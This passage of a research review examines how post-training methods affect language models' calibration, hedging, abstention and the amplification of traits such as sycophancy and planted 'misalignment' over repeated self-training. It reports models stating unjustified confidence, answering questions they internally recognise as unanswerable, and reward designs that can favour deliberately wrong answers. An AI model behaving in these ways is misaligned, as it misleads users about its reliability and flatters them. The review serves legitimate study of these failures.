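| Token probabilities: AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| Stated percentage: accuracy | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| Stated percentage: ECE | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Stated percentage: overconfidence error | 0.426 | 0.363 |
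| Stated percentage: AUROC | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues emphasize the rise in overconfidence error from 0.312 to 0.362, which occurred on all five benchmarks. But the other three error figures fell. Their published formula divides by the total number of answers, so the overconfidence error could not exceed ECE. Several of their values exceed it, so they probably divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins. In the earlier example, that would give 0.25 instead of 0.125. If so, the overconfident answers became more overconfident even as the overall error fell. AUROC fell for both kinds of confidence, which supports Jin and colleagues' view that confidence separates right from wrong answers less well after training.

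Whether ECE rises seems to depend on whether accuracy improves. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary RLVR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the ECE of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, average accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model got better at predicting its own success on a task it was learning, without any special correction for confidence. When it predicted that an answer to a science question would succeed, it was wrong 75% of the time early in training and 34% of the time late in training.

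The damage is clearer for obscure facts, which post-training is unlikely to teach. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four successive versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%.

| Stage | First-token entropy | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
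|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.63 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.82 | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 2.15 | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| RLVR | 1.94 | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The number of confident errors rose from 63 to 852. Much of this increase came from the model being confident far more often, and most of the additional confident answers were right. But a calibrated model should be wrong on at most 5% of answers this confident, and only the base model met that standard. Answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so changes in length don't explain the pattern. Most of the entropy loss and new confident errors came before RLVR.

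Disagreement among a model's answers also stopped being a useful sign of error after instruction tuning. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but 0.51 in instruction-tuned ones, where 0.5 is chance. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the questions that had produced confident errors, 68% of the errors persisted.

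### Does maximizing accuracy require a single answer?

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence is a structural consequence of RLVR. Their first proposition states that, without an entropy term, any policy that maximizes accuracy puts all its probability on one correct response. The proof treats the choice of policy as a linear program:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{y \in Y^+} \pi(y)$$

where Y⁺ is the set of correct responses. A linear program of this kind has an optimum at a corner of the set of possible policies, and each corner is a policy that always gives the same response.

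That proves only that at least one optimal policy gives a single response. Every mixture of correct responses is also optimal, and which mixture a model reaches depends on the course of training, as with the equally rewarded answers discussed earlier.

Even the corrected proposition wouldn't establish overconfidence, because full confidence is justified on a problem where the policy always gives a correct response. Overconfidence also requires that extreme probabilities on the training problems carry over to similar-looking problems where the same response is wrong, as Ma and colleagues argue. This is plausible and fits the HotpotQA results, but the argument is about generalization, and it applies equally to a model that keeps several methods leading to one answer.

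Their second proposition is that accuracy and calibration conflict. In an overconfident model whose correct responses tend to have higher confidence, the update that raises accuracy works against the update that reduces calibration error. Favoring hesitant responses lowers average confidence, but those responses are more often wrong. A single reward for both goals could therefore reduce accuracy.

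However, the calculation holds the accuracy target fixed while the model's responses change. Suppose half of a model's responses are right, with average confidence 0.9 for right ones and 0.8 for wrong ones. Its overall confidence is 0.85, so it is overconfident by 35 points. If training raises the share of right responses to 60% without changing the confidence attached to each, overall confidence rises only to 0.86, and overconfidence falls to 26 points. In this setup, overconfidence grows only if training also raises the confidence attached to individual responses, as sharpening does.

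### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer. The reward subtracts a Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10%. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence.

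The choice of penalty matters because some penalties would let a model increase its reward by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. Under RLCR, which uses the Brier score, such an answer gets a reward of 0, while any answer with some chance of being right gets more on average if its confidence is calibrated. With a logarithmic penalty instead, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.31 even with perfectly calibrated confidence, so the model would get a higher reward by being wrong on purpose.

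| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA: ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Mathematics: ordinary RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 |

On the six datasets other than HotpotQA, RLCR's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.21, less than half that of ordinary RLVR but still large. Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the prompt did. Asking the ordinary RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis reached 0.09.

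Weighting an RLCR-trained model's votes by its calibrated, stated confidence also gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark on models without this training, and none beat plain voting after correction for multiple tests. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reasoning on, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be wrong.

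Ma and colleagues' alternative, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately. Correctness determines the updates to the reasoning and answer tokens, while the accuracy of the stated confidence determines the updates to the confidence tokens. The target for the confidence is a weighted average of the attempt's outcome and the success rate of its group. If six of eight attempts are right and the two have equal weight, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. The group rate makes the target less noisy, and the individual outcome helps the model distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

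| Training method | Confidence measured by | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO | Stated percentage | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Stated percentage | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated percentage | 60.8% | 0.128 |

These figures are averages over the same five mathematics benchmarks. Ma and colleagues conclude that RLCR sacrifices accuracy because it scores 56.5%, compared with 60.4% for GRPO. But GRPO also drops to 57.4% when the model has to state a percentage. When both models have to do so, RLCR is about one point less accurate on average, close to what Damani and colleagues found. The gap is larger on some tests, including seven points on AIME 2024 and five on one set of coding problems. DCPO avoids most of this loss, and removing the separation between its two rewards lowered its accuracy to 57.3% and doubled its ECE. *EpiCaR* (2026) instead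 builds calibration into repeated supervised fine-tuning, and argues that methods such as RLCR are often unstable and sensitive to their settings.

### How much of the overconfidence comes from lost entropy?

Some overconfidence has a different cause. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict chance events, rewarding each prediction with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and half the predictions in a group are 70% and half are 90%. A 90% prediction scores 0.25 higher than a 70% prediction when the event happens and 1.10 lower when it doesn't, so the 70% prediction scores 0.15 higher on average.

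GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes both gaps equal to 2, so the higher prediction scores higher on average by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2, or 0.8. When Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments, GRPO gave an ECE of 0.29. Removing the division reduced it to 0.04 with almost the same accuracy. The ideal model in this 70% example always gives the same answer, so its predictions have no entropy, yet it is perfectly calibrated. GRPO's bias arises when the outcome depends on chance, so it can't explain overconfidence on mathematics problems with fixed answers.

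Limiting the narrowing gives better evidence that narrowing itself does harm. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between preferred and rejected replies widens, so training never stops pushing them apart. Huang and colleagues capped that gap, with a lower cap where the original model was uncertain. After eight passes over the preference data, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it. Higher accuracy with the cap (47.6% compared with 43.8%) explains only part of the difference, because the share of wrong answers that were confident was also lower, at 13% compared with 19%. Even with the cap, calibration still worsened, with ECE rising from 0.28 to 0.36 over ten passes.

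Ke, Zhou and Wu (2026), in *SCARL*, kept entropy higher than the standard algorithms did and also widened the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Their method gives more weight to correct answers the model rarely produces and to wrong answers it produces with high probability. Because the method acts on both entropy and the confidence difference, the result can't show that higher entropy caused the wider difference.

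Losing entropy therefore contributes directly to overconfidence in token probabilities whenever those probabilities sharpen faster than accuracy improves. If the final answers also become less varied, disagreement between them no longer warns of possible errors. Entropy loss is much less closely linked to the confidence a model states as a percentage. RLCR and DCPO greatly reduced errors in stated confidence with rewards that contain no term for variety, so a model can report its chance of being right fairly well even if it gives the same answer every time.

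## Does it stop saying when it is unsure?

A model that loses entropy can still express doubt, and a model can stop expressing doubt even while its answers stay varied. How much doubt it expresses depends on the text that training rewards or gives it to imitate. A model trained to imitate a copy of itself that can see the solution uses far fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe". Reinforcement learning on only answerable problems makes a model less likely to decline unanswerable ones. This last effect is fairly easy to reverse, and one way of doing so lowers entropy further.

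### Three places to express doubt

A model can express uncertainty by hedging in its final answer, with phrases such as "probably" or "I am not sure". It can also use epistemic markers such as "wait" or "perhaps" in its reasoning trace, the working it writes before its answer. Or it can abstain, declining to give a definite answer, for instance because the question leaves out a necessary fact.

Entropy does not by itself determine any of these, just as it does not determine a stated percentage. A model that always answers "Perhaps Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital has zero entropy, even though it hedges every time. If a model instead answers "Canberra", "Sydney" or "Melbourne" a third of the time each, and never expresses doubt, its entropy is 1.10 nats.

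Epistemic markers, words such as "wait" that signal uncertainty, tend to appear where the next-token distribution is spread out. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured an average entropy of 1.34 at these words in one reasoning model, compared with 0.385 over all tokens. Training that narrows the distributions could therefore remove the markers, but it could also preserve them by making "wait" the near-certain next word.

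### Learning from a copy that has the solution

Self-distillation trains a model, the student, to match a copy of itself, the teacher, that has extra information in its prompt. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method in mathematics, describe the steps. The student receives a problem and writes a reply. The teacher receives the problem, a correct solution and the student's reply, and computes a next-token distribution at every position of that reply without writing anything itself. Training then moves the student's distributions towards the teacher's. In Kim and colleagues' notation, the loss is

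$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \parallel \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here x is the problem, c is the extra information, and y_{<t} is the student's reply before position t. The loss updates only the student's parameters.

Suppose the student has just finished a line of algebra and gives "Wait" a probability of 20%. The teacher's prompt contains a solution that confirms the line, so the teacher gives "Wait" only 2%. If all other tokens are grouped together, this position adds 0.30 nats to the loss, and the update makes "Wait" less likely. After a wrong line, the teacher might favor "Wait" instead. But the student isn't given the solution and can't tell the two cases apart, so it learns something like an average of the teacher's behavior. If the teacher rarely expresses doubt, the student learns to express the same confidence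 without the information that justified it.

Kim and colleagues found that the student and teacher disagreed most about words that express uncertainty. The divergence averaged 0.076 over frequent tokens, but 0.146 for the most common form of "Wait" and as much as 0.516 for one form of "Hmm".

The order of the two distributions in the loss also affects variety. When the student's distribution comes first, as here, the student tends to settle on one of the teacher's likely continuations, while the reverse order pushes it to cover all of them. Robert and Qader identify a progressive narrowing of reasoning paths as the method's main failure and argue that extra information makes the narrowing worse.

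### From 182.5 markers to 8.8

Kim and colleagues tested how help in the prompt changes a model's wording. They picked 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, solved on between an eighth and a half of its attempts. They generated replies with different information in the prompt and counted ten markers: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". The last column shows the marker count divided by reply length.

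| Added to the prompt | Share correct | Tokens per reply | Markers per reply | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A reply generated with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

With the full solution, the number of uncertainty markers fell by a factor of 21, because replies were a seventh as long and had a third as many markers per thousand tokens.

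Expressing less doubt is reasonable when the answer is in the prompt, but training the model on such replies caused damage. The team fine-tuned one copy on 800 correct replies generated without help and another on 800 correct replies generated with the full solution in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Before | Trained on unaided replies | Trained on solution-guided replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
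| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

Robert and Qader warn that changing the random seed can move an AIME score by up to 15 points. The losses here are too large and too consistent for seed changes to explain. But the solution-guided replies averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unaided ones about 12,000, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of losing expressions of doubt from the effect of losing everything else in a long trace, including calculations and second attempts.

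### Do the markers themselves help?

For a more direct test, Kim and colleagues penalized the markers during GRPO. Whenever one of the ten words appeared, they capped its advantage at −0.5:

$$\tilde{A}_t = \min(A_t,\,-0.5)$$

A "wait" in a correct answer therefore became less likely, while the other tokens kept their usual advantages. Replies got shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. This is good evidence that suppressing the words lowers accuracy, but it doesn't show that the loss of expressed doubt is the cause. Words like "check" and "alternatively" also introduce verification or a new method, and a model that avoids them may skip that work.

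In a companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the same team inserted expressions of doubt into wrong attempts by two Qwen3 base models. They cut each attempt off partway, added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% of the attempts then reached the right answer. When the cut came 90% of the way through, resampling the rest without the phrase almost never reached the right answer, but resampling with it sometimes did.

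The phrase doesn't identify an error, so it probably works by prompting the model to check. Markers that appear unprompted are unreliable warnings. Across four reasoning models, only 24% of the self-corrections that began without a visible error occurred in reasoning that was wrong. The insertion experiment used only failed attempts, so it can't show how often the same phrase would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

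Kim and colleagues cite results in which SDPO, a self-distillation algorithm, beat GRPO on science questions, tool use and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, with shorter replies and fewer markers of uncertainty. They attribute the difference from their own mathematics results to how varied the tasks are. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, and the coding experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing. Their mathematics set has about 14,000 problems, and they tested on different ones.

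They tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with replies up to eight times shorter. With 512, the shorter replies began to hurt the training score. On unseen problems, SDPO did worst after training on the smallest sets. Expressing doubt therefore seems unnecessary on problems like those the model has practiced, and more useful on unfamiliar ones. But even in mathematics, SDPO can shorten replies without lowering test scores. With its thinking mode off, the same model improved from 67% to 73% on AMC 2023, while its replies became about half as long.

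### Reinforcement learning can raise or lower the count

Kim and colleagues compared SDPO, using the full solution where the model had a reasoning trace, with GRPO, which never shows the model a solution. GRPO had no uniform effect on markers of uncertainty.

| Model | Markers after GRPO | AIME 2024 after GRPO | Markers after SDPO | AIME 2024 after SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Slightly more | 54.7% to 56.0% | Far fewer | About 40% lower |
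| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Fewer | Roughly stable | Fewer still | About 12% lower |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Many more | Large gain | Fewer | 25% to 23% |

The percentages for the first two SDPO runs are relative to the starting scores. The starting style seems to matter. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B used more markers than the DeepSeek model, and GRPO could remove some of them without hurting accuracy. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B wrote short replies with few markers, and GRPO made the replies longer.

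Entropy rose and fell with the markers in some of these runs. GRPO raised it from 0.378 to 0.401 in the DeepSeek model and from 0.100 to 0.291 in Qwen3-8B with thinking off. The runs used Clip-Higher, which tends to raise entropy, so ordinary GRPO might behave differently. SDPO lowered entropy from 0.378 to 0.248 in the DeepSeek model but left it at 0.10 in Qwen3-8B with thinking off, even though replies got shorter.

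Expressed uncertainty falls further if the teacher changes too. When Kim and colleagues let the teacher slowly follow the student, replies shortened faster and accuracy fell further than with a fixed teacher. As the student becomes more confident, so does the teacher, which then gives the student even more confident targets. Asking the teacher to express uncertainty helped only a little, raising the count of uncertainty markers in solution-guided replies from 8.8 to 31.4, compared with 182.5 in unaided replies. Accuracy still fell substantially after training.

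### Answers written from retrieved sources

Something similar may happen when developers generate answers with retrieved documents in the prompt and then train a model to give those answers without the documents. This is an inference, because the experiments above used solutions to mathematics problems. If a document gives the dose of a drug, an answer based on it can justifiably state the dose without hedging. A model trained on thousands of such answers might learn the unhedged style along with the doses, and use it for drugs whose doses it never learned.

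The risk should be smaller if the model is also given documents when people use it, or if the training set includes documents that don't settle the question. To test this directly, researchers could train one model on answers generated with documents and another on answers generated without them, then compare the two models' hedging and accuracy on facts that neither training set covers.

### Declining to answer after reasoning training

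Researchers used to blame missing hedges mainly on preference training. In that account, people comparing two replies tend to prefer the one that sounds sure, the reward model learns this preference, and the language model stops hedging. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how models express uncertainty, also names training for helpfulness as a source of overconfident replies. It cites a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

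Later evidence makes preference training look less harmful than the account suggests. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lack a necessary fact, some rest on a false premise, and some have no known answer. For example, one asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. The paper counts "I don't know", caveats and pointing out what is wrong with the question as abstention.

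A comparison of successive checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model, found that supervised fine-tuning and then DPO raised abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question. The main exception was questions with missing context, where abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The next stage, RLVR, reduced abstention. Because the definition of abstention is so broad, DPO may still have reduced hedging in ordinary answers.

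Kirichenko and colleagues also found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they came from. Developers fine-tuned both reasoning models on another model's reasoning traces, so this result is about reasoning training in general, and the Tülu comparison is better evidence on reinforcement learning. Giving one reasoning model more tokens to think raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed level on one dataset of unanswerable mathematics problems and fell on another. The models' own traces often contained doubts that their final answers left out.

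A pass-or-fail reward can explain the decline. In a group with some correct attempts, "I don't know" gets the same negative advantage as a wrong answer, so training makes it less likely. A guess that is right 5% of the time gets an average reward of 0.05, while abstaining gets 0.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested four models before and after reinforcement finetuning on about 40,000 competition problems. Each prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterward.

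They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares ordinary training with this mixture.

| Model | Unanswerable problems declined: ordinary | With 10% unanswerable | GSM8K accuracy: ordinary | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
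| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% | 80% |

The smallest model did not reliably decline to answer until 30% of the problems in its training mixture were unanswerable. Accuracy sometimes fell more on harder problems, and the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 percentage points on AMC 2023. A manual check also found that only 87% of the altered problems were unanswerable, so some of the training labels were wrong.

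This reward encourages a model to spot unanswerable questions, but not to admit that an answerable one is too hard, because "I don't know" still earns nothing on an answerable problem. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a question is unanswerable, and the model would solve it half the time if it is answerable. Declining earns 0.4 on average and answering earns 0.3. If the question is certainly answerable, guessing is always better, however poor the odds. The trained models did decline many unanswerable factual questions, but that doesn't show they would admit to not knowing the answer to an answerable one.

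### Training a model to act on its own diagnosis

Models that fail to decline an unanswerable question have often detected the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but don't abstain on the unsolvable ones. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that the models identified missing information within about the first quarter of their traces, but kept writing and abstained less reliably than people or instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

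Tsvilodub and colleagues used GRPO with a reward that penalized models for continuing to reason after establishing whether something was missing. Across several models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, abstention improved by 14.7% on average and traces became 44% shorter. The training questions came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also reports better refusals from a 3-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning aimed at abstention. That model matched or beat much larger models that had not had this training.

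Self-distillation can also increase abstention if the teacher gets different information. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gave the teacher a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain otherwise, without giving it a solution. The only training problem was about the cost of a payphone call and left out the initial rate. In each of ten updates, the student wrote 32 replies without the instruction, and training moved it towards the teacher.

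| Qwen3-4B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | 47.0% | 86.1% |
| Correct answers on answerable questions | 90.6% | 87.1% |
| Abstention on answerable questions | 0% | 3.2% |
| Answering despite having noted the problem in the trace | 42.7% | 4.5% |

The entropy of the model's replies dropped sharply during this training. A model's replies can therefore become less varied even as it declines to answer much more often. The loss has the same basic form as in the mathematics experiments, but here the teacher favored abstaining, so the student learned to abstain.

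When Li and Gu restored the sentence giving the initial rate and trained on the complete problem, abstention stayed near its starting level, which shows that the loss of abstention depended on the missing fact. Training on the incomplete problem hardly changed the model's ability to detect missing facts, but it changed what the model did when it detected one. A simple classifier reading the model's internal states separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.957 before training and 0.955 after.

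The method works only if the model already responds to the instruction when it is in the prompt. Longer training made models decline more of the hard science questions they could have answered.

### Do hedge words match a model's confidence?

Hedges help a reader only if they appear on the right claims. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 75 essays by four language models with 150 by people. The models' essays had twice the density of what Bakhshi calls performed hesitancy, wording that sounds uncertain without saying what is in doubt or why. The prompts asked the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have encouraged this wording. Even so, the result shows a model can hedge often without giving the reader much information.

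Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use each hedge consistently, even if people would use it differently. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more replies to the same question and counting the share that didn't contradict it. If 3 of 20 replies contradict a sentence, the confidence is 85%. A hedge's internal confidence is the average confidence of the sentences containing it.

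Across 13 models and 11 datasets, these values carried over fairly well to new questions from the same dataset, with average errors between 0.08 and 0.16. When they were applied to a different dataset, the errors were 0.12 to 0.29. "Probably" can therefore indicate a different level of confidence in trivia than in mathematics. The values for different hedges were also close together, so the choice between "probably" and "perhaps" carried little information.

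Most models ranked the hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For Qwen3-1.7B it stayed at about 0.78. So for most models, a reader can learn more from whether the model hedges than from which hedge it uses. People are also inconsistent in their use of hedges, applying "possible" to probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, according to studies that Ulmer and colleagues review.

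The system prompt in the main experiment told the models to hedge when uncertain, so the results describe how they hedge when asked. The experiment also didn't compare models before and after narrowing. If a narrowed model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, an answer without a hedge would match its measured confidence perfectly but still mislead the reader.

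## Do traits and values strengthen, fade or stay put over rounds of self-training?

In experiments so far, plain imitation has rarely strengthened a model's traits over successive rounds. When each round starts from the same original model and trains it to copy the previous model's text, a trait such as flattering users slightly too often usually fades or holds steady. The trait is more likely to grow when training keeps favoring replies that show it and each round continues from the previous round's weights.

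Trait amplification is the strengthening of a tendency over rounds of training on a model's own outputs. A model's "value" here is also a tendency, which researchers measure either in its behavior or in the views it states. The two measures can disagree. For example, a model may answer an abstract question by ranking honesty above kindness, but call a user's weak poem wonderful. Training that changes the replies to one kind of prompt need not change the replies to the other.

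### Seven traits, copied from model to model

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, as with rounding a number to the nearest ten. The team gave models one of seven traits: a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, and "misalignment", which includes harmful advice such as putting a whole bonus into one startup.

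To plant a trait, they trained a model on a small set of generated examples that showed it. This seed model then wrote the training data for the next model, and so on. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's replies from 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait and for coherence, using 12 questions per trait. If s is the trait score, the change by round j is

$$\Delta_j = s(M_j) - s(M_{\text{seed}})$$

A run counts as amplification if the trait's score is at least 15 points above the seed model's in any round from the fourth onward. If the seed model scores 40, a single score of 55 in one of those rounds is enough, even if the trait then fades. Roe and colleagues chose 15 points to stay above the noise in the scoring.

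In the chat experiments, each round used supervised fine-tuning and restarted from the original model, so only the generated replies carried over between rounds. The prompts asked for advice on personal dilemmas. The lucky trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 replies per round. With 26 seed examples, it fell to almost nothing by the sixth round. With 250 or 1,000 replies per round, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and with enough seed examples the trait lasted at least 20 rounds without strengthening.

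The rare increases were also hard to reproduce. The team reran several of them ten times each, with the same seed model and settings but different random seeds. The lucky trait didn't grow in any of its ten reruns, and sycophancy grew in five of its ten. When the team also retrained the seed model, none of the reruns matched the original increase.

Another set of experiments imitated training on web text. Pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters continued short openings into free-form documents, and the next model trained on those documents. Only 12 of 270 trials (about 4%) showed amplification. In the 32-billion-parameter model, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but held steady or faded with 50. Some of these increases persisted under changes to the batch size and learning rate, so they were less fragile than the ones in chat. The 4% rate applies to the settings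 the team tried and is not an estimate of the risk in a real training run.

### How much of this is chance?

The pattern looks much like the sampling drift that removes rare words. Suppose half of a model's replies show a trait, and each new model exactly copies the trait's frequency in its training sample. The expected share stays at 50%, but with 30 replies per round, the share after four rounds has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, so a 15-point rise is unremarkable. With 1,000 replies per round, the standard deviation is about 3 points, and such a rise would be very unlikely. Small samples can therefore sometimes amplify a trait even when nothing in the training favors it.

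Roe and colleagues mostly saw traits persist or decay, though, whereas pure drift would strengthen a trait as often as it weakened it. They attribute this to lossy imitation. Each new model starts without the planted trait and has to relearn it from a limited set of examples, so some of it is lost. Restarting from the pretrained weights had a similar effect in Le's experiment with OPT-125m, where it seemed to restore missing words. In both cases, restarting keeps later models closer to the original, which preserves rare words and weakens planted traits.

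### When each round builds on the last

Direct preference optimization gave a very different result. Roe and colleagues paired replies from the latest model, labeled as preferred, with replies from the original model, labeled as rejected. They then continued training the latest model instead of restarting. The setup imitates a company that keeps updating one model while its users consistently prefer the newest version.

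The lucky and bliss traits grew under many settings, and in some runs they became extreme. The growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even there the score stopped rising after the second round.

It matters whether each round of preference training starts from the previous round's model or from the original. Suppose each round raises the log-odds of a lucky reply by 0.5, and the original model gives such replies 10% of the time. Six rounds that build on each other add 3 to the log-odds and bring the share to 69%. If every round restarts from the original model, the log-odds rise by only 0.5 in total, and the share stays around 15%.

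Imitation also has a natural stopping point, because a model that matches its predecessor's replies has nothing more to learn from them. Preference training lacks one because the newest model's replies become the preferred ones in the next round, while the rejected replies still come from the original model.

Real users don't always prefer the latest model, and their preferences conflict, so the experiment shows what a consistent preference could do. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a likely candidate for such a preference because people may reliably prefer agreeable replies. That is plausible, but sycophancy wasn't among the four traits they trained this way. As a precaution, they suggest limiting how many rounds of DPO build on consecutive checkpoints.

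### Stronger traits in worse or more varied text

Amplified traits often came with damaged writing. In one supervised run, the lucky score approached its maximum, but the replies were mostly luck-related emojis. In a document run with the misalignment trait, the text stayed roughly grammatical but became short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues see this as a partial safeguard, since a developer is unlikely to release a model that answers questions with rows of emojis.

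The safeguard is weaker for DPO. The judge's coherence scores usually stayed high as the lucky trait grew, although in the DPO example the team examined most closely, the average sentence was far shorter by the fourth round. A bliss model, for instance, wrote a long string of brief reassurances, which a reader could easily mistake for a warm style. DPO is the only regime in the study where a model could become much more biased and still seem to work properly.

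The DPO runs also show that a trait can strengthen without a loss of entropy. Roe and colleagues measured the branching factor, which describes how widely a model spreads its probability as it writes. In the lucky runs, it rose at first along with the trait, as the models found more ways to be superstitious rather than settling on one stock reply. The branching factor fell in the runs where coherence broke down badly.

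Policy entropy can rise while a trait strengthens because the trait is only one feature of a reply. If the share of lucky replies rises from 50% to 90%, the entropy of the choice between lucky and ordinary replies falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats. More varied wording within the lucky replies can easily outweigh that loss. An engineer watching only policy entropy could see it rise and miss that the model's outlook was becoming more one-sided.

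### Political bias in GPT-2, and traits that text doesn't mention

In one imitation experiment, though, a political bias grew as GPT-2 trained repeatedly on political documents it had written. Roe and colleagues cite this result from Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind AuxSpec. GPT-2 is an older and mostly smaller model, and one bias in one model is much narrower evidence than seven traits in several models. But the result does show that plain retraining can amplify a bias.

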